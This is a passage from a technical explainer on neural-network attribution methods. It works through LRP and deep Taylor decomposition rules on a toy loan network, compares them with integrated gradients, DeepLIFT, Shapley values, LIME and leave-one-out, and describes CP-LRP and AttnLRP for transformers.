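For an active neuron without a bias, $a_k$ is the sum of the contributions, so this is the epsilon rule.

In the loan network, $h_1$ has an activation of 3 and an LRP-0 relevance of 6, so its constant is 2. With ε = 1, δ is 1/4, and the reference is an applicant with a quarter of the actual income, years employed and debt. The inputs get 3, 3 and −1.5, which add up to 4.5, or 1.5 less than the relevance of $h_1$. The difference is the value of $h_1$ at the reference, 0.75, times the constant 2. Since $h_1$ isn't zero there, the reference isn't strictly a root point. As ε shrinks to zero, the reference also moves to zero and the rule becomes LRP-0. Samek and colleagues attribute the epsilon rule's greater stability to its reference being closer to the actual input.

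The other rules start from the actual input and move in some direction until the neuron reaches zero:

- Gamma shrinks all the inputs, but shrinks those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast.
- Alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0 shrinks only the inputs with positive weights.
- The $w^2$-rule takes the shortest route.
- The $z^B$-rule heads for the corner of the permitted range where the neuron is lowest.

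The table shows where each rule ends up for $h_1$. The actual applicant has an income of 1, a debt of 1 and 2 years of employment. For $z^B$, the inputs range from 0 to 3.

| Rule for $h_1$ | Reference applicant (income, years, debt) | Relevance from $h_1$ (income, years, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, −2 |
| Epsilon = 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 3, 3, −1.5 |
| Gamma = 1 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 3.43, 3.43, −0.86 |
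| Alpha = 1, beta = 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| $w^2$ | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 4, 1, 1 |
| $z^B$ | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

This makes the rules much easier to interpret. The rule with α = 1, β = 0 gives the debt a score of zero because its reference applicant owes just as much. The $z^B$-rule counts the debt in the applicant's favor because its reference applicant owes twice as much.

### Rules designed for a range of values

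The theory is most useful for rejecting rules that rely on impossible reference points. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reference point with negative activations describes a state that the layer below can't produce. Samek and colleagues point out that the references for LRP-0, epsilon and gamma have no negative values, which justifies using these rules after a ReLU. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, and the reference for $z^B$ stays between them. The $w^2$-rule doesn't limit its reference in this way, so for an applicant with an income of 0.5, two years of employment and no debt, its reference for $h_1$ would have an income of −0.5.

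The same test counts against the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek and colleagues list as having no derivation in the theory. To reproduce the rule's scores for $h_1$ in the original example, the reference applicant would need an income of −0.5, −1 years of employment and a debt of −2.

Montavon and colleagues found some support for this in their digit network, whose pixel values ran from −0.5 to 1.5. Both $w^2$ and $z^B$ gave blurred heatmaps, but those from $z^B$ covered the digits completely and lined up with them better. On CaffeNet and GoogleNet, $z^B$ in the first layer and α = 1, β = 0 above it gave similar heatmaps without the tuning that the older LRP rules needed. These were judgments by eye, and not all of them favored the theory, since the older rules gave sharper heatmaps with less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left that difference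 for future work to explain.

Limiting the inputs to a range narrows the choice of reference point but doesn't determine it. If the loan inputs run from 0 to 3, debt can get any score from −2 to +4, depending on which permitted root point of $h_1$ is chosen. Without a range, any shares of the neuron's relevance that add up to 1 correspond to some root point, as long as no weight is zero. Setting input j's reference value to $a_j - s_j a_k / w_{jk}$ gives it the share $s_j$.

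Montavon and colleagues also prove that $w^2$, $z^B$ and the rule with α = 1, β = 0 produce scores that are never negative and add up to the output, at least for a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases. But they note that these two conditions are weak, because giving all the relevance to the first pixel of every image would satisfy both.

### Where the assumptions fail

Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examined the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They focused mainly on the linear region, the set of inputs around the actual one for which all the sensitivities stay the same. A ReLU network has many such regions, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth. If the reference point lies in another region, the sensitivities there may be quite different, and the error of the expansion can be arbitrarily large.

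Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not avoid this problem, although it was meant to. A valid root point for a layer must still lie in the linear region of the part of the network above that layer, and the propagation rules do not ensure this.

Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they calculated the root points explicitly and compared the sensitivities there with those at the input. LRP-0, gamma, $w^2$ and the rule with α = 1, β = 0 all produced some root points in the wrong region. Some root points gave the same network output as the original input, so comparing the input with them can't explain that output. One untrained network is enough to refute a guarantee, but it shows little about how large the errors are in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper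 networks to do worse because they have more regions.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the constant $c_k$ can't be the same for all inputs, since a different input can produce a different output and therefore a different amount of relevance. They accept that it could be roughly constant within one linear region. Under LRP-0, where $c_k$ is the sensitivity of the output to the neuron, it is exactly constant there, but this isn't true of every rule. With γ = 1 at the output of the loan network, $h_1$ has a relevance of 4.8 and an activation of 3, so its constant is 1.6. If the applicant pays off the debt, the constant rises to 1.87, even though both hidden neurons stay active and the network therefore remains in the same linear region. In a large network the nested sums may well dampen such changes, but this would need to be measured for each network.

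The 2015 theory excludes positive biases so that the origin is always a root point. Sixt and Landgraf object that an output of zero isn't enough to make a point suitable for the expansion. For example, the earlier ReLU neuron with two inputs of 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 has an output of 1. At the origin, the neuron is off and both sensitivities are zero, so an expansion there gives both inputs a score of zero. This is easy to fix for a single neuron, because the derivation can stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the neuron switches off, and give each input 0.5. But in a deep network, moving to that point may also switch neurons in higher layers on or off.

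A smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add a higher order of derivative to the calculation.

### How much freedom the root point leaves

The more serious objection concerns root points that are all valid. Sixt and Landgraf consider two cases:

- If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion collapses into a single one, which is just as noisy as the sensitivities that the theory was meant to avoid.
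- If the root points move with the input, as they do for most of the rules above, the scores in lower layers also depend on how they move. The theory doesn't restrict this, so a suitable choice could justify any explanation.

The second result applies to the exact theory. Practical LRP treats $c_k$ as constant, which removes the extra term. This makes the calculation simple and unique for a given rule, but the theory no longer guarantees the result.

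LRP's developers had partly addressed the constant before this critique appeared. Montavon and colleagues also trained a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below, rather than assuming a constant, and got heatmaps of similar quality on the digit task. This suggests that assuming a constant did little harm there, though the network was shallow. On the choice of rule, Sixt and Landgraf quote the developers' 2019 advice to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That is reasonable advice for designing a display, but an explanation that is easy to understand can still misrepresent the network.

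One could add a principle for choosing the root point. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Kindermans and colleagues treat each input as a signal plus a distractor, the part uncorrelated with the target, and use the distractor as the root point. This gives a different propagation rule, but it requires statistics from the data, so the scores no longer depend only on the network and the input. The framework itself still leaves such choices to its users. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists two of them, the root point and how to redistribute the bias.

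Deep Taylor decomposition therefore justifies several rules rather than selecting one. In 2015 the theory came with a recommendation to use α = 1, β = 0 in every layer except the first. This turned out to produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to the repeated multiplication of non-negative matrices, which quickly converges to a single pattern. The composites that replaced the recommendation use LRP-0, epsilon and gamma, for which the theory also provides root points. Since the theory can derive both the abandoned rule and its replacements, the reasons for switching had to come from experiments.

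## How do related attribution methods differ, and when do they agree?

LRP uses propagation rules, while most other attribution methods measure how sensitive the output is to each input, or remove inputs and record how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces most differences between the methods to a few choices, such as the baseline, what counts as a "missing" input and the path from the baseline to the actual input.

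The table compares six common methods, where $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the baseline and $n$ is the number of inputs. The gradient lists the output's sensitivity to each input, $\partial f / \partial x_i$.

| Method | Score for input $i$ | Baseline | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$ | Zero, implicitly | One forward and one backward pass | What would each input add if the present sensitivities held all the way from zero? |
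| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x' + t(x - x')) \, dt$ | User's choice | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | What does each input add as all inputs move together from the baseline? |
| DeepLIFT | Share of each neuron's change from the baseline, passed back layer by layer | User's choice | Two forward passes and one backward pass | How does each neuron's change divide among its inputs? |
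| Shapley values | Average change when input $i$ joins the others, over all orders | One input or a set of them | $2^n$ runs if exact, fewer with SHAP | What does an input add on average, whichever inputs came first? |
| LIME | Coefficient of a linear formula fitted to altered copies of $x$ | Replacement values for removed inputs | One run per copy | Which simple formula best imitates the model near this input? |
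| Leave-one-out | $f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = x'_i)$ | User's choice | $n + 1$ runs | What would change if only this input were missing? |

### Methods that use gradients

Gradient times input uses the slope only at the actual input, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

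Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Software approximates the average by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by summing the scores, because the exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

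The choice of baseline is harder to check. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, since it contains no objects. But because a black pixel doesn't differ from that baseline, it always gets a score of zero, even if the network used it to recognize a black cat. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

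DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between them. Its Rescale rule then works backwards like LRP, but replaces each activation function's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. This gives roughly the same result as integrated gradients with much less computation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods' scores were highly correlated on most tasks but diverged on an LSTM text network, which multiplies activations together.

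### Methods that remove inputs

Leave-one-out is the easiest method to explain to a user, but it misses redundant inputs. If the output is the larger of x and y, and both are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero although together they account for the whole output.

Shapley values avoid this by also considering what happens when other inputs are missing. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the joint earnings of a group among its members. For the loan network, with an income of 1, two years employed and a debt of 1, the first step is to compute the score for every subset of the inputs, setting the rest to zero:

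| Inputs present | Loan score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 4 |
| Years | 2 |
| Debt | −1 |
| Income and years | 7 |
| Income and debt | 2 |
| Years and debt | −1 |
| All three | 4 |

The next step is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one changes the score:

| Order | Income | Years | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, years, debt | 4 | 3 | −3 |
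| Income, debt, years | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Years, income, debt | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Years, debt, income | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Debt, income, years | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Debt, years, income | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **1.83** | **−2.17** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 4 because every row does. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set S of inputs comes before input i:

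$$\phi_i = \sum_S \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come first.

Every additional input doubles the number of subsets, so 20 inputs already require more than a million runs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of faster methods:

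- KernelSHAP runs any model on a sample of subsets and estimates the values by regression.
- TreeSHAP computes exact values for models built from decision trees, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the trees.
- DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT's rules with several baselines and combines the results.
- GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data.

These methods don't specify what it means for an input to be "missing". The interventional version replaces a missing input with values from reference cases, regardless of the other inputs. This can create implausible applicants, such as one with twenty years of employment and no income. The conditional version uses only values that fit the inputs still present. This avoids implausible cases but can credit inputs that the model doesn't use. If a model used only income, and income and years employed always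 rose together in the data, each input would get half the credit.

The two versions of Shapley values agree only when the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree on which version to prefer, but recommend the interventional one as the default for data tables. They also recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values say which version they used.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates copies of the input with some features removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are similar to the original. No linear formula can match all eight subset scores of the loan network, so the result depends on the weights:

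- If all eight subsets count equally, the best fit gives income 4.25, years 1.75 and debt −2.25, plus a constant of 0.25.
- If only the full input and the three subsets that lack one input count, the fit gives the leave-one-out scores, 5, 2 and −3.
- KernelSHAP forces the formula to match the scores for no inputs and for all inputs. With three inputs, it weights the other six subsets equally, which gives the exact Shapley values.

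KernelSHAP is therefore LIME with a particular choice of weights. In practice, both methods sample the subsets, so two runs can give different scores for the same prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on synthetic data and found SHAP more stable. It also notes that LIME takes more computation than TreeSHAP and requires the user to choose how many features the formula may include.

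### When the methods give the same scores

With a zero baseline, most of these methods agree on the loan network:

| Method | Income | Years | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 4.33 | 1.83 | −2.17 | 4 |

LRP-0 also gives the matching scores. They match because the network follows the linear formula 5 · income + years − 3 · debt wherever these methods evaluate it. Both hidden neurons stay active along the whole line from zero to the applicant, and removing a single input never pushes either neuron's sum below zero.

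Shapley values also depend on cases further from the applicant. With income alone, the sum at $h_2$ is −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0, so the loan score is 4 rather than the 5 that the linear formula gives. With debt alone, the ReLU replaces a negative sum at $h_1$ with 0, and the score is −1 rather than −3.

The general match between LRP-0 and gradient times input in ReLU networks follows from a proof by Ancona and colleagues that works layer by layer. Suppose each neuron k in some layer has a relevance of $a_k g_k$, its activation times the output's sensitivity to it. This is true at the output, where the sensitivity is 1. If $z_k$ is the sum of the contributions to neuron k, LRP-0 gives each neuron j in the layer below

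$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \, \frac{a_k}{z_k} \, g_k$$

For a ReLU neuron, the ratio $a_k / z_k$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. This ratio is also the slope of the ReLU, so the last sum equals the output's sensitivity to neuron j. The same step works for every layer down to the inputs.

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores also add up to the output. With biases, the two methods still match if $z_k$ includes the bias, but part of the relevance then goes to the bias.

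The proof fails for other activation functions. A sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01. The ratio of output to input is then about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed on networks with sigmoids, concentrating the relevance on a few inputs. The match also doesn't hold for composites, which apply other rules in many layers.

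Ancona and colleagues compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out. All five give the same scores in a fully linear model. They also gave the same scores in a shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently of its context.

Ancona and colleagues got a different result with a sigmoid network that recognized handwritten digits. They removed pixels from an image of a zero in the order of each method's scores. The leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one pixel at a time, so it can miss pixels that matter mainly as a group.

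### Comparing the methods by axioms

Researchers also compare attribution methods by axioms, which are conditions that a method should satisfy for every model. Three are especially common:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. If the output at the baseline is zero, this is conservation.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, as a case where this is desirable.
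- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same output for every possible input get the same scores, even if their layers and weights differ.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | In special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes, unless the network multiplies activations | Yes | No |
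| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Not in general | Yes, if the formula keeps every input | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Depends on the rule and the biases | LRP-0 yes, positive-only rules no | Depends on the rule and the biases |

The loan network's output is the weighted sum $2h_1 - h_2$, so under linearity its scores should equal twice the scores for $h_1$ minus the scores for $h_2$. LRP-0 gives the inputs (2, 2, −1) for $h_1$ alone and (−1, 2, 1) for $h_2$ alone, which combine to (5, 2, −3), the same as its scores for the whole network. The rule with α = 1, β = 0 violates linearity. It gives (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.33, 0.67), which combine to (3, 1.67, −0.67), but its scores for the whole network are (2, 2, 0). Sarpong and Commey list LRP as linear without limiting the claim to certain rules.

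Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. Their example is a pair of networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. So f and g always have the same output. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ it is 1, and with a zero baseline the scores work out as follows:

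| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the sums | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias keeps its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Gamma = 1, bias keeps its share | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 |

Whether LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function depends on the version of LRP. When the bias keeps its share of the relevance, LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so networks that compute the same function get the same scores. The gamma rule can give them different scores whether or not the bias keeps its share. Merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer can also change LRP scores, even though the network still computes the same function.

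Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such differences are undesirable because training can arrive at either network by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that the scores may then carry information about the network's architecture. This is clearly a defect for a loan applicant, since both networks would give every applicant the same result, but less clearly so for an engineer who wants to know how a particular network's layers produce a result.

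Axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. Averaging slopes along any path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, satisfies all three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, also treat interchangeable inputs alike and satisfy the three axioms.

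Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither can raise the output while the other stays at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

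### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered disagreements between methods. The interviewees mostly defined disagreement as a difference in the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all thought raw values from different methods could not be compared.

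The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on several kinds of models:

- In a neural network that assessed criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated rankings for some of the defendants.
- In a network that classified news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
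- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large image regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the defendant data, gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions. The two quantities differ even in a linear model like the horsepower formula.

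Methods that address the same question can also disagree. On the news texts, KernelSHAP's rankings correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.4 with those of other methods, including some that also measure contributions. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features, and it was similar or greater for neural networks compared with simpler logistic regression models.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of bar charts for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve disagreements, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

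A more systematic response is to trust a result more when several methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, does this with TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and marks contradictions for closer inspection. Agreement makes it less likely that a result is an artifact of one method, but methods can share a bias. In *Feature salience* (2026), most attribution methods gave similar results for images with watermarks, but the importance they gave to a watermark depended mainly on how much it stood out and little on whether it was informative for the task.

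Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks for agreement between attribution methods as well as accuracy. This may help someone building a new model, but it can't show which method was right about an existing one.

The choice of model can affect attributions as much as the choice of method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones, often did not. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to models whose outputs match on every possible input, not just on the available data.

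Sarpong and Commey propose checking three things before concluding that two methods really disagree: that both explain the same output and features, that both use the same baseline and treatment of missing inputs, and that each has a small approximation error. The loan network's leave-one-out and Shapley scores pass all three checks, so they differ because the methods measure different things.

Their survey also proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which is not yet an established standard:

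1. The model and the exact output explained
2. The features, and any processing of the scores before display
3. The baseline
4. The treatment of missing inputs
5. The path or sampling method
6. The axioms satisfied
7. The approximation error and random seeds
8. A check that the scores change when the model's weights are randomized
9. At least one measure of faithfulness or stability
10. The known weaknesses that apply

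The baseline is probably the most important item for the loan network's Shapley scores. The scores compare the applicant with someone who has no income, no employment history and no debt. The applicant scores 1 point higher than someone with the same income and debt but only one year of employment. If that person is the baseline instead, the whole point goes to years employed, and the score for debt changes from −2.17 to 0.

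## How is relevance propagated through transformers and language models?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. LRP's ordinary rules assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. A transformer also multiplies and divides computed values by one another, so LRP needs additional rules. The two main proposals, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, can give quite different scores for the same prediction.

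### Attention and normalization

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block, which is a small neural network, processes each token separately. Skip connections add each step's input to its output.

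For attention, the layer computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It updates a token as follows:

1. It multiplies the token's query $q$ by the key $k_i$ of each token $i$, which gives a score $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.
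3. The weights multiply the values, and the output is the sum: $o = \sum_i p_i v_i$.

A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

For example, a model might rate film reviews using a single attention head and vectors of length 1. The review contains the words "brilliant" and "decent", and a separate query token collects the result. The query is 1 and the keys are 1.1 and 0, so the scores are 1.1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 8 and 4, the rating is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

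Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (5, 1) has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (1, −1).

### Where the older rules fail

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient times input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) started from this equivalence in *XAI for Transformers* and found that conservation fails in both attention and layer normalization.

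In the review example, the gradient-times-input scores add up to 8.6 rather than 7. Each word affects the rating through both its value and its attention weight, and the method adds the second effect to the first. Ali and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the difference depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors being weighted. The difference can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

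Layer normalization causes a bigger problem, because almost all the relevance disappears. Doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change the normalized result, so the products of each input and its gradient add up to zero. With two entries, as in (5, 1), the result is always (1, −1) as long as the first entry is larger, so both gradients are zero and both entries get a score of zero. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it was supposed to explain.

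### CP-LRP: hold the weights fixed

The solution of Ali and colleagues, which later papers call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants. Attention is then an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(v_i) = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_j p_j v_j} R(o)$$

"Brilliant" contributed 6 to the rating and "decent" contributed 1, so these are their scores. The query and the keys get nothing.

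CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. In the example, the entries 5 and 1 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the first normalized entry is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Since the average depends on both entries, the 5 contributes 1.25 to this value and the 1 contributes −0.25. If the normalized entry has a relevance of 1, the two entries receive these amounts as their relevance.

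The method takes very little code. A programmer marks the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, then computes gradient times input as usual.

Ali and colleagues tested the attention and normalization rules, separately and together, on nine datasets. For text, they started with a blank input, restored the words from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On a set of short film reviews, the average probability was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for gradient times input. The attention rule alone raised it to 0.855, the normalization rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908, so nearly all the gain came from the normalization rule. On longer reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input. The two rules together had the best average on all nine datasets, though often by a small margin.

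They also used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in a model that classifies film reviews, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the result most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the strongest pushes towards negative.

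### AttnLRP: divide relevance between weights and values

CP-LRP shows which values an attention head used, but not why the head gave a word so much weight. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the weights too, using a three-step method.

First, it splits the relevance of each product $p_i v_i$ equally between the weight and the value:

$$R(p_i) = R(v_i) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_j p_j v_j} R(o)$$

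This splits 3 × 4 = 12 evenly into 6 and 6, as Shapley values do with a baseline of zero. For longer vectors, the rule applies to each entry of the output, and a weight's relevance is the sum over entries.

Second, it passes the relevance of the weights back through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j) \Big)$$

The subtraction reflects how tokens compete for attention. A token gets relevance here to the extent that its weight received more than its proportional share.

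Third, it splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key, since the score is their product.

In the review example, the values of "brilliant" and "decent" receive relevance of 3 and 0.5, and so do their attention weights. The softmax rule then assigns relevance of 1.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) ≈ 0.4 to the attention score of "brilliant" and 0 to that of "decent". Half of the 0.4 goes to the key of "brilliant" and half to the query.

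| Method | "Brilliant" | "Decent" | Query token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| CP-LRP | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| AttnLRP | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.0 | −1.0 | – | – |

The AttnLRP scores add up to 3.9 rather than 7 because the softmax step absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a bias. Even if all attention scores are zero, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of the attention doesn't come from the attention scores. They also tried strict conservation, by distributing the missing relevance over the attention scores or by passing it straight through. On one passage about Mount Everest, this produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

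The leave-one-out scores in the table come from masking a word, so that the other word gets all the attention. Without "decent", the rating would rise from 7 to 8, but neither LRP method gives "decent" a negative score. AttnLRP's softmax rule could in principle reflect the words' competition for attention, but the key of "decent" is 0 here, so the word's share is multiplied by 0.

AttnLRP and CP-LRP use the same rule for layer normalization, and both usually pass relevance unchanged through activation functions. They therefore differ mainly in attention and in other places where a network multiplies two computed numbers, such as the gates in the feed-forward blocks of some newer models.

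Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several language models. The two Llama 2 columns below show the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, where a larger gap is better. The other two columns show how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer to a question about a text.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
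|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attention rollout traces information back to the input by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, and this version also weights them by gradients. It performs better than CP-LRP on three of the four tasks. CP-LRP does especially badly on Mixtral, which uses an additional softmax to choose a few of several "expert" blocks to process each token.

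For image transformers, the attention rule matters much less than the rule for ordinary layers. Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image models if speed matters.

Arras, Puri and colleagues proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that programmers can also implement AttnLRP by modifying gradient times input. To split a product's relevance equally between its two factors, the software computes the product as half of itself plus a constant equal to the other half, which halves the gradient without changing the output. This implementation ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on a small BERT model and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3 model.

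DynamicLRP works on basic operations rather than whole layers, and it recovers missing activations with what Lee and Millan Arias call promises. When the backward pass lacks the activations it needs to divide some relevance, it postpones the division and continues, recording for each operation it passes how to recompute the output and how to distribute relevance. Once it reaches stored activations, it computes the missing ones and completes the postponed divisions.

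### The order of multiplication

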